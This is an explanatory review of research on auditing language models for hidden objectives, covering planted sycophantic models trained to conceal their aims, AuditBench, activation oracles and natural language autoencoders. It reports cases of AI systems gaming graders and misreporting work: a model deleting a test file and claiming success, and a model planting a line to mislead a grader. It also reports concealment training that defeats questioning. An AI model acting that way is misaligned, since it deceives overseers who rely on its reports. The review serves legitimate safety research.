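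1. They trained it on invented documents describing the 52 biases, so that it believed reward models really have them.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five.
3. They trained it never to admit why it behaves this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Without the third kind of training, the model readily said that it wanted a high score, which would have made for a short audit.

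The five held-back biases test whether the model learned an aim or just a list of habits. A model that had only picked up 47 habits would have no reason to show the other five behaviours, but this model exploited biases it had never practised exploiting. Only the model's belief that reward models score these behaviours highly connects them, so Anthropic concludes that it behaves this way to get a high score.

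That seems the most natural explanation, but the model might instead have learned to act out whatever the documents describe, without having the score as an objective. The evidence for the planted objective is also mostly behavioural, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the methods that the objective is meant to test.

### The blind game

The researchers who trained the model kept the details from four teams of auditors. After an open-ended investigation, the researchers told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours. The teams then had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, they had to state that the model exploits errors in reward models and identify the biases.

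Among other methods, the teams chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks, such as putting chocolate in a sushi recipe, which it explained as adding depth of flavour. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of its answer as a private note about what it should remember not to mention, and it sometimes completed the note by mentioning reward models.

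Three of the four teams succeeded. The fastest found the crucial training data after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Each successful team made its breakthrough when it found the small set of documents about reward-model biases. It could then read the full list or ask the model what it knew about the subject.

This makes the success of three out of four teams less impressive than it sounds. The auditors had to investigate substantially to connect the documents to the model's behaviour, but they didn't have to recover the objective from the model alone. Anthropic acknowledges that a real model's training data may not contain a small subset that explains what is wrong with the model, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

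### What sparse autoencoders added

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model text such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that the text activated until it found one for reward-model biases. This looked like a way to extract information that the model contained but would not output.

The researchers later found a simpler explanation. They put the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks training documents by how similar they are in meaning to the query, and it found the incriminating documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so nobody needed to look inside the model to match them.

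The sparse autoencoder did better when the auditor started from a strange behaviour, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette only turns up other recipes. But features for reward-model biases were active alongside the cooking features while the model was writing the recipe. The researchers switched those features on and off and established that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is some of the best evidence that the model represents something about reward models and acts on it, though representing the biases is not quite the same as wanting a high score.

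People can't play the auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave it to AI agents with chat, data-search and interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. The team had developed the agents on this game, so these win rates may overstate the agents' ability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since found that agents with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, can sometimes succeed on a similar benchmark without the training data.

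### An open copy that is harder to question

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the sycophantic model using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They kept the original documents, but used direct preference optimisation on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers to teach the model to exploit the biases. The model also exploited the five biases they held back. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised worse, so training on many examples of a behaviour doesn't automatically produce the general aim behind it.

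Two questioning tricks used on the original model also worked on the copy until the concealment training, and almost never worked afterward. The first has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, since the model was trained to keep the secret only as the assistant. It revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples from the original model. The second has the model continue a third-person text about why the assistant is behaving strangely, and it revealed such information in 11.4% of samples.

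The copy's internals still contained a clue to its objective. One feature of a standard sparse autoencoder was active when the model added unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, all of which are on the list of biases. The feature was also active on the documents about the biases, even though this autoencoder, unlike Anthropic's, had never been trained on them.

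However, Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they had planted, and they found the feature by looking at the 20 most active ones on prompts from their own training set. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would have misled someone without that knowledge. The researchers ran no auditing game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone win one.

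### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A test on one model with one objective can't show which auditing tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise.

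Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways to plant it with two ways to hide it. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown it. To hide the behaviour, they either trained the model to imitate answers with the confessions edited out, or used KTO, a method that also penalises the confessions. Before the training to hide the behaviour, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The team report that KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

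The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran every combination of model and set-up 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
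| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that someone else began, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a tool that holds many probing conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely between the models in these averages. Across all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with KTO. On that hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

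The winning tool, which has the model continue raw text, led because it did so well on the document-trained models. With help, it exposed the behaviour in 87% of audits of those models with the weaker concealment training and 83% with KTO. Its overall average of 58% implies only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. This gap makes sense, because a model that has read 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will tend to produce something similar when it continues a text. In the human game, too, the best way to find the answer was through documents that stated it.

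### Why tools that look inside did worse

Five of the tools used the model's internals: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into word predictions. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, and they lowered the success rate on the KTO models by three to four percentage points.

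Sparse autoencoders did help in particular cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when specific legislation came up. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

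Part of the explanation is that some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary answers, so auditors can find them without looking inside the model. The comparison was also uneven. The best prompting tools could try up to 100 new scenarios at a time and take hints from the agent, while the sparse autoencoder, activation oracles and logit lens gave the agent readings from the same 50 generic prompts every time. A model that changes its behaviour only for Anthropic researchers may have nothing unusual in its activations when no such researcher is present.

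In the comments on *AuditBench*, one reader said the results meaningfully lowered their confidence in using interpretability for audits. They were especially surprised that the internal tools suffered about as much as questioning did, since the concealment training had targeted only questioning. Another reader agreed about current methods but thought much better ones might exist, since researchers have tried few of the possible methods. The second view seems closer to right, but it is a hope about future tools and doesn't help auditors now.

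### Good evidence and failed audits

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool without the agent, by asking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The team calls this the *tool-to-agent gap* and gives three reasons for it.

First, agents neglected good tools. When agents had to write their own prompts for the tool that continues raw text, they never used it in two thirds of runs. Agents that could write the start of an answer often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

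Tools also distracted the agents. An agent that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as an agent with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

Finally, recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were close to the answer, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model gets peppier as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents attributed it to sycophancy.

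Evidence can also get lost in a more realistic audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, though not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the other two in individual transcripts, one of which contained a stated intention to sabotage, but it left this evidence out of its summary of thousands of transcripts. The person found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

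Better auditors should narrow the gap, and Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when the team chose it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 to audit. After training, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and the improvement carried over to AuditBench's models. With their first two rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, as long as the training also included models with nothing to find.

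### Finding the habits without the aim

Most of AuditBench's 14 items are behaviours rather than objectives. An auditor who reports that a model flatters everyone is right whether the model has the objective of winning people's approval or just has a flattering style. The reward-model sycophant is a harder test because the auditor has to find the single objective behind dozens of behaviours.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used the same tool in both tests. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a single small set of extra weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. These weights often make a new model describe its behaviour too. AuditBench's agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper reports 58% for continuing raw text,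 which suggests that the lead is small.

The open copy of the sycophant was asked 100 general questions. With the extra weights, it admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without them, but it never said that it was trying to score well with reward models. An overseer with that list could correct 16 faults but would have no warning of the other 36. The way the extra weights were trained may explain why the aim went unreported. Each copy used in that training had a known behaviour to report, and none had a hidden aim behind dozens of behaviours.

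### Are planted objectives too easy to find?

All this evidence would be less useful if planted objectives were easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give good reason to think that they often are. They ran a model before and after its extra training on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between the two sets of activations at each of the first five tokens:

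$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ in a middle layer. The texts were unrelated to the extra training, but the difference still revealed what the training was about. The researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, then asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model began explaining how to bake a cake. An AI agent with this kind of information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

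The trace probably appears because all the training examples share a subject, so the model learns to represent that subject all the time. An objective that developed over millions of varied tasks might not leave such an obvious trace. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace, but sometimes also stopped the model from learning what the researchers wanted to teach it.

If this objection is right and planted behaviours are unusually easy to read from activations, the poor results of the internal tools in AuditBench look worse. However, none of the 13 set-ups compared a model with its original version, and that comparison is how Minder and colleagues found the trace. Planted objectives can also be harder to find than natural ones, since researchers train these models specifically to resist questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues reply that nobody knows which kind of training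 best matches how hard future models will be to audit, so auditors should test their tools on many kinds. That is sensible, but all four of their kinds are still narrow training on a behaviour that someone chose.

A more direct reply is to test the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, do this by measuring how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They train it on blatant examples while allowing only a fraction $p$ of the trainable weights to change, and compare the result with training all of them:

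$$R = \frac{\text{strength of the behaviour after training a fraction } p}{\text{strength after training all the weights}}$$

A model that already has a hidden behaviour should need fewer weights to show it openly. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run, but only on prompts that are hard to find. With 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from an unmodified one, though the researchers had picked models that already showed their hidden behaviour clearly.

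So at least one method works on both planted and natural behaviours. But the auditor has to supply examples of the behaviour, and therefore must already suspect it. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied the side effects of fine-tuning instead. They collected 213 publicly available models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes, and measured how much each model's willingness to help with harmful requests had changed. They then trained extra weights, similar to those of Shenoy and colleagues, that make a model report such changes in itself. This also worked for models and kinds of harm that the training had not included. These changes are closer to what auditors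 will face, because in many cases nobody intended them. But a model can become more willing to answer dangerous questions without acquiring a new objective, so the study tested only whether models can report unplanned changes in behaviour, not unplanned objectives.

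## Can a model's internal activity be translated into sentences about its aims?

Probes and sparse autoencoders give auditors scores and labels that someone still has to interpret. Two newer tools produce sentences. *Activation oracles* answer questions about another model's activations, and *natural language autoencoders* turn activations into text and back. Both can show what a model is processing at a particular moment, sometimes including information that doesn't appear in its answer. There is much less evidence that they can find an objective that governs the model's behaviour in general. Both also often produce false claims.

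### Asking an oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, and learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a model was following, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
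- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations

The prediction task makes up about 60% of the examples. In all of them the oracle receives activations and never the text they came from.

To use an oracle, an auditor writes a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the other model's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each question mark:

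$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 200, the software adds a vector of length 10 that points the same way as $v$. The oracle therefore gets the direction of the activation at a size it can handle.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that keep secrets. Each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On another model, which follows coded instructions that it won't reveal, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. These results are impressive because the oracles had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, writing "The secret is" at the start of the user's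 message and letting the model finish the sentence still worked better than the oracle.

A secret word is also much easier to find than an objective, because the auditor already knows that there is a secret and that it is a word.

### Is the oracle reading or guessing?

An oracle can give a plausible answer without learning anything about the model's internal state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls one way this happens *text inversion*. The oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, as anyone with the transcript could.

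To test for this, researchers gave Qwen3-32B some problems that were complete and some that lacked a necessary measurement. They collected 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", which could occur in either case. The words were identical, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing information. In a separate set of 77 questions, about half of its answers were vague or generic.

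An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations it receives. Qwen's oracle is a copy of Qwen, so when someone asks whether Qwen is hiding information about Tiananmen Square, the oracle already has the same information. It sometimes revealed more when it received no activations.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the poor results come from a bias toward answering "No". In their sycophancy test, the original oracle answered correctly only half the time, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUC of 0.83. This bias may not explain the oracle's AUC of 0.60 in Jakkli and colleagues' sycophancy test. It could do so only if they calculated the AUC from the oracle's answers rather than the probabilities.

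Bauer and colleagues also retrained the oracle on questions about a model's own reasoning that the nearby text doesn't answer. The new oracle is more specific and invents less, but they describe its gain in capability as marginal and say it still hallucinates frequently.

An oracle's rating of its own confidence doesn't reliably indicate when it is wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word game, with 6,000 questions for each of four oracles. Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One answered "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

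Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the answers agreed worked much better. In one case, an oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both the correct word, "blue", and an incorrect one, but agreement was 75% for "blue" and 10% for the incorrect word. Bauer and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 47% to 94% when they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, but only 19% of the items met that threshold.

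The best results came from making the oracle choose among the 20 possible words. For Gemma-2-9B, this raised accuracy from 22% to 59%, because the oracle could no longer give a generic answer such as "secret". But an auditor looking for a hidden objective has no list of candidates, as Torrielli and colleagues point out. The auditor can still use agreement between samples to decide which answers to check first.

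It would be natural to train an oracle on the very model under suspicion, so that it gets used to that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They made copies of Qwen3-8B that gave hints about one of five secret words, and compared oracles with different training:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Secret word named correctly |
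|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so they had received the information but did not report it. Undoing the training in some of the middle layers partly restored the answers. The oracles probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout the training activations but was hardly ever the right answer. The experiment covers only five words and one small model, and the gap was smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret. The result is still worrying for audits, because an objective that a model always pursues might also be present in nearly all its activations.

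### From activation to text and back

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need them, because it checks a description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make one like this:

1. They copy the model they want to read twice. One copy, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it. The other copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and outputs an activation. It keeps just the layers up to the one that the original activation came from.
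2. They give both copies a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need to keep in mind to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
3. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of a new activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation.
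4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that gave the closest match, while ordinary training reduces the reconstructor's errors. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, training minimises the average squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\right]$$

The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

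$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if outputting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even then, the reconstruction misses 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

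### Why the text can be false

The loss compares two lists of numbers, so it would be just as low if the verbaliser wrote gibberish that the reconstructor had learned to decode. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The warm start, and a penalty for drifting from it, keep the text readable.

Readable text could still hide a private code, for example in the order of its points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore shuffled the points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

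Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. A false description can be sufficient, just as a witness who reports a blue Volvo may lead the police to the right car even if it is a blue Saab. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that activations could be converted to text and back, not that the descriptions were good.

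*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time, removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstructor's output more than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

The warm start may also make the descriptions sound more like reports of thoughts than they are. Opus has instructions to describe what the language model "must be 'thinking about'", but it can only guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

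Descriptions can also become less useful as reconstructions improve. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed autoencoders for Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of training. Results on every test they used improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how Qwen had solved a maths problem or when a passage was written. Details that matter to an auditor may contribute little to rebuilding the activation, so training can replace them with something that contributes more.

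### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

The most interesting readings about aims come from Anthropic's audits of its own models. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The autoencoder's text described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned one.

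Anthropic's system card for the same model describes a task in which Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test. It deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it, and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The autoencoder's text just after the deletion included "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'", and reasoning about a grader appeared at roughly 10% of the tokens.

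A sparse autoencoder gave only partial support, with an active feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the text because the theme came up so often, and suspected the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That is reasonable, but the prompt had told the model that most of its reward came from making the failing tests pass, so some of the text about grading may simply reflect what the model had just read.

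A finding from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 avoids this problem. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader even though neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos 5 also reasons at significant rates about being graded, and does not always put this into words.

The position of a description can matter as much as its content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's text referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not been planning to deceive anyone. Another method, which traces how features affect an answer,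 confirmed that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result. An auditor who read only the description that mentioned deception would have recorded the wrong aim.

### Auditing the sycophant again

The reward-model sycophant is a better test because researchers planted its objective. Earlier audits had relied heavily on the training documents about reward-model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include those documents, then gave both tools to an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

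According to Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions throughout the answer, and found one in which this was identified as a known reward-model bias.

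The autoencoder also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. It made no difference to agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the incriminating documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so the autoencoder was close to a distraction.

A win rate of 12% to 15% is low, but it is a real advance on needing the answer to be in a searchable file. It is less clear what the agents recovered, because a report could win by showing that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, without showing that it wants a high score. The autoencoder also didn't help agents find more of the model's odd habits.

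The verbaliser began as a copy of the sycophant, so it had already been trained on the documents. Its mentions of reward-model biases might have come from its weights rather than the activations, much as Qwen's oracle could produce statements about Tiananmen Square without any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their training drew out knowledge the sycophant already had. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku would help show how much came from the activations. An auditor may not care where the information comes from, but the source matters for the claim that the sycophant represents its objective while it writes a recipe.

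The result also depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. Autoencoders trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the network, the depth the researchers used in their main evaluations, produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have had earlier work to suggest which layer to read.

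Oracles have the same problem. Torrielli and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the network, and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. Bazzani and Mossing addressed this by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. This made it better at naming secret words and artificially injected concepts that were easier to read in earlier layers.

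### Which claims can an auditor believe?

Natural language autoencoders often get details wrong. While Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another description, for a passage about Korean records, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject.

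Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur, and try to confirm anything important by another method.

Translating a model's internal activity into sentences can work well. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions of its internal activity referred to Russian long before the answer began. That led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

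Training can reduce the false details. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

The wording of a question is another source of error for oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalisers into oracles and found that simple rewording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" leaves the answer open, whereas "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" suggests one. They therefore regard an unprompted description as better evidence than an answer to a question. An oracle asked about Russian, for example, might well have said yes because the question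 suggested it.

All the checks on details compare a description with the text the model was reading. Nobody can check in the same way whether Mythos Preview was really worried about a penalty. Recurrence is also weaker evidence here, since a verbaliser could make the same mistake about a model's reasoning at every token.

The best available indirect check is to change something that should affect the model's internal state and see whether the descriptions change accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's belief that it is being tested. They compared tests with real use, made tests more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from suspicion. The share of transcripts with descriptions of suspicion generally moved in the expected direction, even when the model said nothing about being tested. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 16% of transcripts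 had such descriptions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. They take this to show that the measure tracks the belief, but they don't claim that the 16% figure is accurate.

An auditor could test a claim about an aim in the same way. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing what a model believes about its grader would be a good start, because descriptions of a wish to please the grader should change along with the model's behaviour. Edits made through an autoencoder's text can also change what a model does, which suggests that at least some of the text describes something the model uses.

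### Momentary aims and standing objectives

When Mythos Preview deleted the test file, it may have been trying to avoid a penalty. That would be a momentary aim, active at particular tokens in one task, whereas a standing objective governs many situations. If the sycophant wants high scores from reward models, that same objective explains its recipes, its code and its film recommendations. A model can have a momentary aim without the standing objective, for instance if it seeks a reward only because the current prompt mentions one.

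Natural language autoencoders describe one activation at a time, and oracles usually read a short run of activations from a single text. Both can therefore detect a momentary aim directly, but they can detect a standing objective only if the model represents it in the activations they read. A model may pursue an objective without ever representing it. The Sokoban network's aim, for example, seemed to be built into its weights, with no separate representation to read.

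Even an aim that the model represents may be visible in only a few places. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions of activations from the start of the model's answer named a secret word far more often than descriptions of activations from anywhere else, so averaging over a longer stretch hid it. But signs that Qwen had invented a fact were spread across the invented passage, and averaging made them clearer.

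An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every activation in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. When they tested whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, they sampled 50 tokens from each long response and detected suspicion less often than they would have by reading the response itself.

One way to look for a standing objective is to check whether the same aim appears in unrelated situations. Descriptions of the sycophantic model's internal activity mentioned reward-model biases for several kinds of prompt, which is some evidence of such an objective. But one of those prompts, "What is your hidden goal?", raises the subject directly, and others were chosen to provoke the model's odd habits.

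Comparing a model's activations with those of its original version, as Minder and colleagues did, may be more promising. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an autoencoder the difference in activations between secret-word models and their originals. It recovered the word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles could similarly detect from innocuous prompts that a model had been trained on, for example, risky financial advice. Both methods reveal the subject of the training, but not yet what the model is trying to achieve.

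Knowing a model's standing objective should also help people predict what the model will do when its circumstances change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these tools help with such predictions. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

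They collected many changes of this kind, only some of which altered the model's behaviour. An AI agent then had to predict which ones did, either from the transcript alone or with the help of an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

The reason for the failure probably also applies to hidden objectives, although the tools might do better with those, since the behaviours here were mostly ordinary oddities. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But the autoencoder's text included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered, so the agent had to guess.

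## Can a language model's aims be edited once they have been read?

Developers can test a description of a model's aim by editing the part of the model it refers to, and they might also use such edits to repair the model. A good repair would work in situations that nobody tried while making it, last through further training, and leave the model's other abilities unchanged. It should also depend on having read the aim, because if developers could have made the same change without knowing the aim, its success is only weak evidence that reading aims is useful.

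An edit can also change behaviour without touching an aim, as when the maze mouse followed a false signal of where the cheese was.

### Editing a description

A natural language autoencoder lets researchers edit an activation by rewriting a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number between 0 and 100. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

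The researchers edited the activation at the token that closes the line of code:

1. The verbaliser describes the activation, and the researchers change "reward" to "penalty" in the description.
2. The reconstructor turns the original and the edited descriptions into activations. Subtracting the first from the second gives a vector $\Delta$, which the researchers average over five descriptions.
3. They add this vector to the model's activation $h$ at that one token:

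$$h' = h + \alpha \|h\| \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

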